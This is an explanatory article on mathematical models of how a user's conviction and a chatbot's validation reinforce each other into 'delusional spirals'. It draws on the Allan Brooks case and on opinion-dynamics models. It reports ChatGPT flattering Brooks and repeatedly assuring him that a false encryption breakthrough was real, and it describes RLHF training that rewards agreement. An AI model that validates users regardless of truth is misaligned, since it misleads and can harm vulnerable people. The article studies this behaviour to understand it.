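# Feedback-loop models of belief amplification between a user and a chatbot

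## The loop between a user's conviction and a chatbot's validation

A feedback-loop model of belief amplification uses equations or a simulation to describe a conversation in which a person's belief and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other. The person states a belief, the chatbot affirms it, the person returns more certain, and the chatbot affirms the stronger version. The models are meant to show when this process levels off, keeps growing, or leaves the person stuck in the belief.

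Interest in feedback-loop models followed several reports in 2025 about people who came out of long chatbot conversations certain of plainly false things. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots harmed them, had documented almost 300 such cases by the time *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* appeared in 2026. In it, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues presented what they believe is the first formal computational model of the process.

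### The case of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from outside Toronto with no history of mental illness, gave the New York Times his entire ChatGPT history. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* is a syndicated copy of the resulting report, and *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) adds dated quotations.

On 6 May 2025 Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number pi. He remarked that mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT replied that this was an "incredibly insightful" way to put it. He then suggested that numbers might change over time. Thirty-six messages after his first question, ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil". When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy". By 15 May he was writing to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police about a supposed break in modern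 encryption. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. On 24 May he described the theory in neutral terms to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. He then passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour, until ChatGPT replied that the discovery was false.

Brooks wrote about 90,000 words in that time, and ChatGPT produced more than a million. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran OpenAI's classifiers over one conversation of more than 200 messages. According to Milton, the classifiers marked 86 per cent of the chatbot's messages as unwavering agreement and 91 per cent as flattery about how unique Brooks was.

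Brooks's case is vivid but makes a poor experiment, because nobody knows what he would have come to believe with a blunter chatbot. He was also using cannabis, and at least one old friend told him he might be onto something. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the Times, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

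### One round of the loop

Each exchange has the same four steps: the user expresses a belief, the chatbot replies, the user updates the belief in light of the reply, and the user sends a new message based on the updated belief, which begins the next exchange. The last step makes the process a loop. If the user's next message did not depend on the update, the chatbot could still persuade the user, but the change in belief would not influence the chatbot's later replies.

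Validation here means a reply that affirms or supports the claim the user has just made. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to validate what the user says whether or not it is true. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare replies, a second model learns to score replies as the raters would, and further training shifts the chatbot towards replies with high scores. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a finding by Sharma and colleagues that, in data from the AI company Anthropic, raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. The scores can therefore come to reward agreement.

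This tends to happen but is not guaranteed, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the conditions in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Under light training pressure, agreement with a false claim becomes more common if agreeing replies earn a higher average score than correcting ones. The size of the shift also depends on how often the model agreed before this stage of training. If it nearly always corrected the claim, there are hardly any agreeing replies for training to promote.

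Chandra and colleagues represent a chatbot's sycophancy with a single number, the sycophancy rate π, which is the probability that it selects a given reply to validate the user rather than to inform her. Real replies can be hard to classify this way. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, one rater noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged a user's false claims but often opened the correction with a short phrase that seemed to validate them.

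A delusional spiral is a conversation in which confidence in a false claim keeps rising. The term describes a process and is not a diagnosis. Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'* uses it more loosely, to include the chatbot's emotional reassurance and the absence of the pushback that a friend or therapist would give. Chandra and colleagues need an event that a computer can count, so they add a stricter term, the catastrophic delusional spiral, in which the user reaches a set level of confidence in the false claim (99 per cent in their simulations) within a set number of rounds (100). This threshold definition is probably more useful than the first. Brooks is one of the clearest cases, but he wavered dozens of times, so a definition that required confidence to rise at every step would exclude him.

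A sycophantic chatbot in this sense validates whatever the user said last. Neither definition requires it to aim at the false belief, and any spiral is a by-product of that validation.

### Measuring conviction

Conviction is how strongly a person believes a claim. It can be expressed as a probability p between 0 and 1, but many of the models use log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Log-odds are zero when the person is undecided, positive when they lean towards the claim and negative when they lean against it.

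| Conviction | Odds in favour | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

The log-odds scale is useful because it lets us add up independent pieces of evidence. If a user reads a fact that is one and a half times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false, that adds ln(1.5), or 0.41, wherever the user started. One such fact takes an undecided user from 50 to 60 per cent, and twelve independent facts of the same strength take her just past 99. Moving from 90 to 99 per cent takes slightly more evidence than moving from 50 to 90, although the percentages make it look like a much smaller step.

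The addition rule holds only for independent evidence. A chatbot that restates the user's claim in better prose provides no new evidence, and it matters a good deal whether the user adds 0.41 anyway.

### Belief, statement and output

A user's belief, the user's statements and the chatbot's output are separate quantities that are easy to confuse. Nobody observes the belief itself. Brooks told ChatGPT that he was downplaying the theory to his brother, so his brother heard a weaker belief than Brooks held. Brooks also asked repeatedly whether he was crazy, which reads as doubt, but he kept writing to security agencies.

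Chandra and colleagues model a user's beliefs separately from her statements. Their simulated user draws each statement at random from her belief, so if she is 60 per cent sure of a claim, she voices it 60 per cent of the time and voices the opposite otherwise. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, work from donated chat logs and have only the text, so their model uses the log-odds that a message endorses a delusion. Chandra and colleagues state belief as a plain probability, but converting one scale to the other would not make the numbers comparable, because 90 per cent in the simulation is a person's confidence in a claim, while 90 per cent in the chat-log model is the chance that a message endorses a delusion. A user might start writing in a more delusional style without becoming surer, for example by picking up the chatbot's vocabulary, or might become surer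 without writing any differently.

Several models give the chatbot a "belief" or a "conviction" of its own. In these models, the word refers to a tendency to produce certain text given the text so far, and does not imply that the chatbot holds anything to be true.

The Brooks case shows why the phrase "given the text so far" matters. Times reporters gave excerpts of his conversation, fewer than 20 messages at a time, to two other chatbots, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both confirmed the breakthrough, much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. When Brooks himself first put leading questions to Gemini, it replied that, if the theory were viable, his mind would be almost without precedent, but it gave the estimate near zero when he later asked neutral ones. A modeller can treat the probability of a validating reply after a given history as a variable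 that rises and falls, without asking what Gemini "really" believed about the theory, which would be an odd question.

Starting a new conversation is less likely to reset the loop than it used to be, because some chatbots now keep a memory across conversations. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the Brooks transcript for the Times report, pointed out that a new chat doesn't really start fresh when this feature is on.

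### The *folie à deux* hypothesis

The loop was described in words before it was modeled mathematically. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining the psychological risks requires looking at how chatbot defects interact with human biases, not only at the defects themselves. The paper first circulated in July 2025 and later appeared in *Nature Mental Health*. They call the process bidirectional belief amplification. At its extreme, they write, it resembles *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

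Their argument depends on the chatbot leaning towards validation, which they trace to RLHF, and adapting to the conversation, so that a firmer statement from the user draws a firmer reply. The assumptions about users are fairly ordinary. People give extra weight to information that fits what they already think, and they reason towards conclusions that comfort them. They also tend to take a fluent, confident answer as a sign of knowledge, and to underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. The user then expresses the strengthened belief in the conversation, and that text influences what the chatbot writes next.

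Dohnány and colleagues add that users who come to treat a chatbot as a companion will find the chatbot harder to doubt. This looks like the weakest part of their model. They concede that direct evidence for it is limited, and they cite one study, on a general knowledge task, in which seeing the chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious.

Proponents of the hypothesis expect subtler forms of the loop in the general population, but they expect people with mental health conditions to be at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, possibly because they give new information too much weight relative to their prior beliefs. In a model, each reply would change such a user's belief more. Isolation can also increase the risk by removing other people who might object. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM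 Chat Logs* (2026) draws on cognitive models of psychosis in which an overvalued idea is more likely to become a delusion when it meets uncritical validation instead of ordinary social reality-testing.

It is unclear whether some vulnerability is a precondition for a spiral or only makes one worse. Chancellor, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, thinks AI can trigger a spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. Chandra and colleagues provide evidence against a strict precondition: their simulated user, an ideal reasoner with none of the usual biases, still spirals in some runs. The simulation shows what is possible in principle but gives little evidence of how often it happens to real people.

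Dohnány and colleagues support this with a small simulation. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini talked for ten turns about a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch. One played a user with some degree of paranoia, and the other played the chatbot, under instructions that ranged from reinforcing the paranoia to asking open questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Over 300 conversations, paranoia in a chatbot message predicted paranoia in the user's next one (coefficient 0.37), and the influence from user to chatbot was slightly stronger (0.45).

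The two streams of text moved together. But the "user" was a language model following a persona, and the authors accept that this limits what the result can show about human minds. Two positive coefficients also don't amount to runaway growth. We multiplied them and found that a one-point push on the simulated user returns as about 0.17 of a point after one trip around the loop. Our calculation leaves out how far each speaker's earlier messages shape that speaker's later ones, which could make the push last much longer.

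### What equations can add

A formal model is useful because it has to specify when mutual influence between a user and a chatbot leads to runaway conviction. The verbal account, that each side influences the other, is compatible with a user whose confidence drifts from 50 to 60 per cent and stays there, and with one whose confidence reaches 99 per cent. A model may imply, for instance, that conviction levels off if the chatbot's sycophancy rate is below some threshold and runs away if it is above, and the model must then include a value for that threshold.

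Mehta and colleagues point out that influence accumulates when the effect of one delusional message lasts until the next arrives, and that the system tends to damp itself when the effect fades sooner. In an invented example, every validating reply adds one unit of influence. If half of the total survives until the next reply, the total levels off at 2; if nine tenths survives, it levels off at 10. Both totals level off because the replies come at a constant rate and strength. If more influence on the user also brings more validation from the chatbot, the total may not level off.

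A formal model is also easier to falsify than a verbal account. A serious rival to the loop model holds that the chatbot has little or no causal effect and that the user's delusion would have developed in much the same way without it. Radio and television have long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. Both accounts predict transcripts full of agreement, so reading more transcripts will not show which is right. Their equations differ, however, because only the loop model includes a term for the effect of the chatbot's past messages on the user's next one. If that term does not improve the prediction, the result is evidence against the loop. An improvement would support the loop, though some unmeasured third factor might still be influencing both the user and the chatbot.

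A model of the loop should reproduce at least two features of the Brooks case. Brooks started out idly curious about pi and ended up warning governments, so the model must allow a user's beliefs to move well beyond where the conversation began. His conviction then collapsed in a single day, after a verdict from outside the conversation, so the model must also allow belief to fall.

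## Why models of averaging opinions cannot produce extreme ones

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how people's opinions change as they influence one another. Its classic models date from the 1950s to the 1990s. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) sets them out for any closed group of two or more, so a user and a chatbot are the smallest case. These models represent an opinion as a number, which can stand for an attitude or for how certain someone is of a claim. None of them produces a delusional spiral, and knowing why narrows down what a model of the loop has to include.

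### DeGroot averaging

Morris DeGroot's model of 1974 has one rule: at each step, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and other people's. For a user with conviction u and a chatbot whose replies express conviction c, both written as probabilities, the rule is

u(next) = (1 − a)·u + a·c

c(next) = (1 − d)·c + d·u

Here a is the weight the user gives to the chatbot's reply, and d is how far the chatbot's output shifts towards the user's statement. Both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the user starts at 0.9 and the chatbot at 0.5, with a = 0.2 and d = 0.5, so that the chatbot adapts faster than the user does. By our own calculation, the conversation runs like this:

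| Round | User | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.796 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.789 | 0.778 |
| 4 | 0.787 | 0.783 |
| Limit | 0.786 | 0.786 |

The two end up closer to the user's starting opinion than to the chatbot's, because she changes her opinion more slowly. But she is still less sure than when she started.

Different weights would move the meeting point, but not above 0.9, because a weighted average never lies outside the range of the numbers that go into it. *Discrete-Time Polar Opinion Dynamics with Susceptibility* (2017) concludes that, across a whole network, the highest opinion never rises and the lowest never falls. *Multiagent Social Influence* (2025) gives a short proof by induction. If every opinion in one round lies within the starting range, the next round's opinions are averages of numbers in that range, so they lie within it too. Mathematicians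 call this the convex-hull bound. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the starting opinions. The bound also holds for log-odds, where the same weights applied to 2.20 and 0 give a limit of 1.57, or 83 per cent.

The bound still allows ordinary persuasion. A user at 0.6 who talks to a chatbot fixed at 0.95 will move towards 0.95. A purely sycophantic chatbot, like the one Chandra and colleagues model, has no fixed position that could draw her away from her own view.

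Conversations between language models sometimes exceed the bound. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three copies of a model rank possible diseases for a set of symptoms, then revise their rankings over five rounds, with each copy seeing one neighbour's previous answer. They ran this 90 times across three open-weight models. In some runs, the probability of the correct disease rose above the highest value that any copy had started with.

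One proposed explanation for opinions moving beyond the range of the visible ones is a hidden anchor, a fixed opinion of the model's own that keeps pulling on its answers. For Llama-3.1-70B, the anchor model predicted changes in unseen runs much better than averaging alone did (a mean R² of 0.44 against about 0.05). For gpt-oss-20b, averaging alone predicted better. The anchor is therefore probably real for some models and an artefact of fitting for others. Even where it is real, averaging still cannot produce an opinion more extreme than all of its inputs. The opinions settled within the range of the anchors, so they could move past the visible opinions only because an anchor lay further out.

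### Attachment to the first opinion

Friedkin and Johnsen extended DeGroot's model by letting people stay attached to the opinion they began with. In the form given in *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026), applied to our user, the rule becomes

u(next) = s·[(1 − a)·u + a·c] + (1 − s)·u₀

where u₀ is her first opinion and s is her susceptibility. At s = 0 she is completely stubborn, and at s = 1 the rule is DeGroot's.

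If the chatbot mirrors her exactly, then c = u, the bracket reduces to u, and the rule becomes s·u + (1 − s)·u₀. A user who starts at u₀ stays there in every round, whatever the value of s. The weight a has dropped out, so how much she trusts the chatbot doesn't matter. Mirroring also doesn't preserve a change that came from elsewhere. If an article lifts her from 0.6 to 0.9 and s is 0.8, she is at 0.84 after one round and 0.79 after two, and she continues back toward 0.6.

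A chatbot that mirrors the user's views with a delay behaves differently from one that mirrors them immediately, but it doesn't amplify them either. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model personal assistants that keep a running record of their users' values. At each step, the record moves part of the way towards the user's current values, and the assistant's influence moves the user part of the way towards the record. They compare the record to Friedkin and Johnsen's anchor, except that it trails behind the user.

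We removed the other influences in their model (friends, the social environment and random exploration) to see what the assistant does alone. A user whose record is accurate keeps the same opinion. One who changes her mind is pulled part of the way back. If the record closes 5 per cent of the gap between it and her opinion at each step, and she closes 20 per cent, she ends up keeping only a fifth of the change. Tomašev and colleagues worry about this effect as value lock-in, where people's values stop keeping up with a changing world, but it does not strengthen anyone's conviction.

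### Bounded confidence

In bounded-confidence models, people average only with those whose opinions are close to theirs. For a pair, the DeGroot rule applies while u and c differ by less than some limit, and otherwise the user ignores the reply. In a large population, this splits people into separate clusters.

A user at 0.9 with a limit of 0.2 is unaffected by a sceptical friend at 0.5. But a chatbot that always answers within 0.2 of her latest statement always has an effect, because it moves whenever she does. Tomašev and colleagues use a smoother version of this limit, where the probability that someone uses the assistant falls as the distance between her values and its record grows. They point out that this allows a "trust trap", in which use stays high as long as user and assistant agree, even if both have lost touch with everything around them.

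Bounded confidence may well explain why a spiral can continue despite a friend's objections, but not why conviction rises. *Multi-dimensional extensions of the Hegselmann-Krause model* (2022) proves for one version of the model that the range of opinions never grows, and in our user-chatbot pair, a friendly reply at 0.85 would still lower the user's opinion from 0.9.

### Two ways past the bound

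An average can't exceed its largest input. So a model of amplification needs either a larger input or a rule other than averaging.

A larger input is a reply stronger than the statement it answers. For example, if the user's weight stays at a = 0.2 and the chatbot always replies halfway between her conviction and certainty (1), a user who starts at 0.6 reads a reply at 0.8 and moves to 0.64. She then reads a reply at 0.82, and so on. By our calculation, she passes 0.99 in the 36th round, although she only averages her conviction with the chatbot's replies.

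*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models a feedback loop between one reader and one news aggregator. Opinions run from −1 to +1, and every article's position is either −1 or +1, so it is nearly always more extreme than the reader's. Her new opinion is a weighted average of her first opinion (0.15), her current opinion (0.70) and the latest article (0.15). She is more likely to click on headlines she agrees with, and 95 per cent of the time the aggregator recommends the side with the higher click rate so far.

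With these weights, we calculate from their formulas that a reader who starts at +0.30 settles on average near +0.60 if the aggregator comes to favour her side, near −0.30 if early clicks happen to tip it the other way, and near +0.15 if it chooses articles at random. A mild leaning can therefore double or change sign, depending partly on luck, but it stays well short of 1 because her initial opinion keeps pulling her back. Rossi and colleagues also found that more extreme readers click more, so an aggregator designed only to maximize clicks gets more of them as its readers become more extreme.

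A result about automated accounts supports the same condition. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe, 2026) adds a bot with a fixed bias to a network of people who voice yes-or-no opinions. The bot moves everyone towards its side only if its bias is stronger than the belief the network would have reached without it, so agreement that is weaker than what people already think doesn't push them further.

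The alternative to averaging opinions is to add their log-odds. If a user who is 60 per cent confident treats the chatbot's echo of her view as a second, independent opinion, her log-odds rise from 0.41 to 0.81 and her confidence rises to 69 per cent, even though the reply was no stronger than her own statement.

### Baumann and colleagues' echo-chamber model

Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, add up influences rather than averaging them. *Physical Review Letters* published the model in 2020. Each simulated person i has an opinion x, which can be any number. Its sign shows which side the person is on, its size shows how strongly, and 0 is neutral. The opinion changes at the rate

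dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + K · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(t) · tanh(α·xⱼ)

The term −xᵢ makes person i's opinion fade towards neutral when they have no contact with anyone. Aᵢⱼ is 1 while person j is influencing person i and 0 otherwise, and K is the strength of social influence. The function tanh is S-shaped and flattens out at −1 and +1, which limits how much one person can influence another, however extreme their opinion.

The parameter α, interpreted as how controversial the topic is, determines how quickly the push approaches that ceiling. On a highly controversial topic, someone with a mild opinion already pushes almost as hard as an extremist.

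A small example of our own shows how this can move an opinion outside the convex hull. In it, K = 3 and a person is in constant contact with one partner whose opinion stays at 0.5. Her opinion settles at about 2.7, more than five times her partner's, when α = 3, but at less than 0.08 when α = 0.05, because the push is then too weak to offset the fading.

The simulations used 1,000 people whose opinions started evenly spread between −1 and +1. A further parameter, β, controlled homophily, the preference for contact with similar people. With K again at 3, three regimes appeared:

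- Neutral consensus (α = 0.05, β = 2). Every opinion fades to zero. This happens even if everyone starts on the same side, whereas under averaging a group that agreed would simply stay where it was.
- One-sided radicalisation (α = 3, β = 0). The whole population moves to one side and far beyond the range in which it began.
- Polarisation (α = 3, β = 3). People form two opposed camps. The camps eventually collapse into one, but the time this takes grows at least exponentially with β.

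Without homophily, the switch from consensus to radicalisation happens at roughly α = 1/((1 + r)·K·m·⟨a⟩), where m is how many others a person contacts when active, ⟨a⟩ is the average activity, and r is the chance that a contact influences both people. With the values used in the simulations, this threshold is about 0.54. More activity or more two-way influence lowers it.

Baumann and colleagues compared the model with Twitter debates on abortion, gun control and Obamacare. In both, the more active users held more extreme opinions, and people's opinions resembled those of their contacts. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the model, because the match is qualitative and each data set covers about a week around an event. The data therefore can't show that contact made anyone more extreme.

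### Biased assimilation

The simulated people in that model interpret each other's opinions without bias. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012) adds such a bias. It builds on a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave people on opposite sides of an issue the same inconclusive evidence and found that their views became more extreme. People tend to accept evidence that supports their views and look for flaws in the rest, which is called biased assimilation.

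Dandekar and colleagues first prove that DeGroot averaging can never increase disagreement across a network, however strongly people prefer like-minded contacts. They then add a bias parameter b. For a user at u who gives weight w to her own opinion and weight 1 to a partner at c, the rule is

u(next) = (w·u + uᵇ·c) / (w + uᵇ·c + (1 − u)ᵇ·(1 − c))

The partner's support for the claim counts more when the user already believes it. Setting b = 0 reduces the model to ordinary averaging. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, distinguishes this mechanism from bounded confidence. A biased reader gives more weight to what she likes, but she doesn't ignore anyone.

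The rule becomes much simpler if w = 0, so that the user's previous opinion matters only through her bias, b. When we rewrite the rule in log-odds, her new log-odds equal b times her old log-odds plus her partner's. If b = 0.5 and the partner is a fixed source at 60 per cent, such as a newspaper, the user settles at 69 per cent. This agrees with the paper's theorem on fixed sources, under which only a bias above 1 drives a person all the way to one extreme or the other.

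If the newspaper is replaced with a chatbot that mirrors her exactly, each round multiplies her log-odds by 1 + b. The same user, starting from 60 per cent, now passes 99 per cent in six rounds. An exact mirror had no effect under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, but here it pushes a user with any bias above zero towards certainty, because the chatbot's answers become stronger each time her view does. A user who starts at 40 per cent moves in the opposite direction and ends up rejecting the claim.

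Six rounds is almost certainly too fast for real people. The first round takes her to only 62 per cent with w = 1, compared with 65 per cent with w = 0. The value of b for a person talking to a chatbot is also unsettled, and Dandekar and colleagues leave the strength of the bias to future experiments.

### From a crowd to a pair

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should count as a distinct clinical condition, uses the echo chamber metaphor for chatbots in its title. Only part of the mathematics applies to chatbots, because homophily affects whom a person contacts, and someone with only one possible partner contacts that partner with probability 1 whatever the value of β.

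Polarisation also disappears, because two people in constant contact who hold opposite opinions pull each other back towards neutral. We calculated from the equation of Baumann and colleagues that such a pair either fades to neutral or radicalises together on one side, with the threshold at K·α = 1.

In a crowd, people find agreement by moving towards those who already share their view. A chatbot user does not need to select like-minded partners, because the chatbot's replies adapt to her, as they did in the simulated conversations of Dohnány and colleagues. This could make a chatbot harder to leave behind than a group, since someone who changes sides in a crowd loses touch with her old contacts, while a sycophantic chatbot keeps agreeing with her after her view changes.

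Two-way contact still matters when the model is applied to one user and one chatbot, and probably matters more than in a group, because a chatbot answers every message. When Baumann and colleagues reduced the chance of mutual influence, highly active people got less feedback from their contacts and radicalised less. The link between activity and extremity may also hold for a user and a chatbot. Brooks's 90,000 words would fit it, although a person who is already convinced might write more.

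How quickly the chatbot adapts also matters. A chatbot that mirrored only the latest message would echo doubt as readily as belief, so it would help a wavering user give up the belief. But Brooks got reassurance whenever he voiced doubt, which looks more like the slow-moving record in the model of Tomašev and colleagues, with replies that reflect the whole conversation so far. A realistic model may need a chatbot that adapts quickly when the user's belief strengthens but slowly when it weakens.

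## Counting an echo as new evidence

A user who adds an echo of her own view to her log-odds counts the same evidence twice. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) named this mistake persuasion bias and defined it as a failure to account for possible repetition in the information people receive. They wrote about groups of people, with applications to politics and marketing. A user and a purely sycophantic chatbot are an extreme case, because the chatbot's replies contain no evidence beyond what the user told it.

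### Repetition in a group

In the model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person starts with one private measurement with some random error. In every round, people report their current estimates to whoever listens to them. Each then updates by DeGroot's averaging, weighting each person's estimate according to how accurate they think that person is.

This is correct in the first round, when the measurements are independent, but it is a mistake from the second round on, because the estimates that reach a person then include measurements she has already heard, including her own. A rational person would remove those repeats, but people in the model treat every report as new evidence.

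The group moves towards a consensus, and the new result is that a person's weight in that consensus depends on who listens to them as well as on how accurate they are. If many people listen to someone, directly or through others, the group counts that person's measurement many times.

Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested this prediction on groups of four students. Each student received a private signal about a target number and then sent estimates to the others for sixteen rounds. A diagram of who heard whom was always in view, and the experimenters paid the students for accuracy. All four signals were equally good, so each deserved a weight of 25 per cent. In one lopsided network, the weights came out like this:

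| Person | Heard by | Weight predicted by persuasion bias | Weight estimated from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 and 4 | 38% | 36% |
| 2 | 3 | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 19% | 22% |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 36% | 34% |

Persons 3 and 4 each had two listeners, but person 4's predicted influence was nearly twice person 3's because one of person 4's listeners was person 1, whom everybody heard.

The fit is impressive for a model with no free parameters, though no group ever reached complete agreement. An earlier experiment by other researchers, on a different network, found that people who listened to many others also gained influence, which persuasion bias doesn't predict. When Brandts and colleagues tested that network, their results were again closer to what persuasion bias predicts. So the bias looks real in this kind of task, but there is some doubt about how general it is.

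The averaging rule is surprisingly harmless for a user and a chatbot. Suppose each has one equally good measurement and gives both measurements equal weight. After one exchange, both hold the midpoint, which is the correct answer given the evidence, and further exchanges don't change it.

Both parties become too sure of their estimate. Statisticians measure the evidence behind an estimate by its precision, and the precisions of independent estimates add up. If each measurement has a precision of 1, the midpoint has a precision of 2. If both parties keep treating each report as independent, each believes the precision to be 4 after the second exchange, 8 after the third and 16 after the fourth, although only two measurements exist and the estimate has not changed. This calculation is our extension of the model, because the rule that Brandts and colleagues tested keeps its weights fixed and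 does not track certainty.

### From 60 per cent to near certainty in four rounds

With a yes-or-no claim, being surer and holding a more extreme view are the same thing. Suppose a user starts with log-odds of 0.4, or about 60 per cent, and a chatbot returns her view at exactly the strength she expressed. If she counts each reply as independent evidence, she adds her own log-odds to themselves, so they double every round, from 0.4 to 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4. After four rounds she is 99.8 per cent sure, though she has learned nothing new about the claim.

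Full credit is surely too much. A user who leaned towards a claim by a hair, at 51 per cent, would pass 99 per cent in seven rounds, and ordinary conversations with chatbots don't make people certain of everything they idly suggest. A more cautious user might credit each echo at a fraction w of its strength, so that

log-odds(next) = (1 + w) · log-odds

When w is 0.1, her log-odds grow by 10 per cent a round and her confidence passes 99 per cent in round 26. When w is 0.01, this takes 246 rounds.

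The biased assimilation model gave the same equation for a chatbot that mirrors the user exactly, with the bias parameter b in place of w. In that model the user overrates evidence that agrees with her, while here she fails to notice that the evidence is her own view repeated back. We could not tell which was happening from a record of her conviction alone.

An echo might instead be worth a fixed amount however strongly it comes back. That seems plausible if the user registers only that the chatbot agreed and pays no attention to how emphatically. Growth is then linear. We calculated both versions for a large and a small credit:

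| How the user credits an echo | Log-odds after rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4 | First round above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Its full strength | 0.80, 1.60, 3.20, 6.40 | 4 |
| One tenth of its strength | 0.44, 0.48, 0.53, 0.59 | 26 |
| A fixed 0.4 | 0.80, 1.20, 1.60, 2.00 | 11 |
| A fixed 0.04 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.52, 0.56 | 105 |

The two small-credit users are both at about 64 per cent after four rounds, but after 26 rounds one is past 99 per cent and the other is at 81 per cent. Researchers would therefore struggle to distinguish exponential from linear growth in a short experiment, and the difference matters a great deal in a conversation as long as Brooks's.

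In both versions, the user eventually reaches any given level of confidence, as long as the credit is above zero and nothing else lowers her conviction between messages. This is a weakness of the model as a description of people, whose confidence does stop rising at some point.

### Where the double-counting can happen

So far the user has made the mistake. She reads a paraphrase of her own claim and takes it as a second opinion.

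The chatbot can also count an echo as new evidence when the user restates her claim. Someone who writes the same thing in five messages has supplied one opinion. If each restatement makes a validating reply more likely, the chatbot is responding to the number of assertions and not to the evidence for them. Suppose the user's belief stays at log-odds of 0.4, or 60 per cent, and the chatbot's output shifts by 0.4 each time she states it. After five messages the output expresses 2.0, or 88 per cent. This breaks the assumption of an exact mirror, because the reply is now stronger than the statement it answers. That is enough to pull the user's belief upwards even under plain averaging.

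Double-counting can also happen within the chatbot's side of the conversation. A language model writes each reply from the text so far, including its own earlier replies. If it called the user's theory promising in its third message, that judgement is part of the input for the thirtieth, and the model can treat it as an established fact. This can continue even if the user's belief grows no stronger and they only type "go on". Researchers can estimate from chat logs how strongly a chatbot's past messages shape its later ones.

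These two problems have different remedies. A warning that chatbots tend to repeat their users' opinions might help a user who mistakes paraphrase for corroboration, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from building on its own earlier praise. Starting a new chat without memory removes the accumulated text but not the user's inflated conviction, which she then brings to the new chat in her first message.

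### Subtracting what the recipient supplied

Belief propagation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, is a standard way for nodes in a network to exchange evidence without counting it twice. Its central rule is that a node's message to a neighbour should contain all the evidence the node has except what came from that neighbour.

Suppose the user has evidence worth 0.4 and the chatbot has a relevant fact of its own worth 0.2. Together they have evidence worth 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of 65 per cent.

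1. The user sends 0.4.
2. The chatbot adds its 0.2 and reaches a total of 0.6.
3. Before replying, it subtracts the 0.4 that came from the user and sends only 0.2.
4. The user adds 0.2 to her 0.4 and reaches 0.6.
5. For her next message she subtracts the 0.2 that came from the chatbot, which leaves 0.4, the same as before.

The exchange has settled on the right answer, and more messages don't change it. If each side instead sends its whole total and the other side adds it, the user's log-odds go from 0.4 to 1.0 after one reply and 2.6 after two. She is then 93 per cent sure on evidence that justifies 65 per cent. If the chatbot has no evidence of its own, it should send back zero. "I have nothing to add" would be an accurate reply to many messages, but raters would probably not score it highly.

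The rule gives exact results with two parties and on any network without loops. In a network with a loop, evidence can return to its source by a route the rule doesn't block. For example, a friend might join the conversation, so that the user, the chatbot and the friend all talk to one another about the claim. Only the user has any evidence, still worth 0.4. She tells the chatbot, the chatbot tells the friend, and the friend tells her. Each has followed the rule, which stops the friend from repeating the chatbot's message to the chatbot but not to the user, because the message didn't come from her directly. The same evidence also travels in the other direction, from the user to the friend, then to the chatbot and back to her.

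In our calculation, which assumes that nothing is lost or distorted in transmission, the user's log-odds are 1.2 after the first full circuit and rise by 0.8 with each one after that, so she passes 99 per cent confidence on the sixth. Following the rule makes the growth linear instead of exponential but doesn't stop it. If each pass weakens the message a little, the totals often level off, though usually at values that represent too much confidence.

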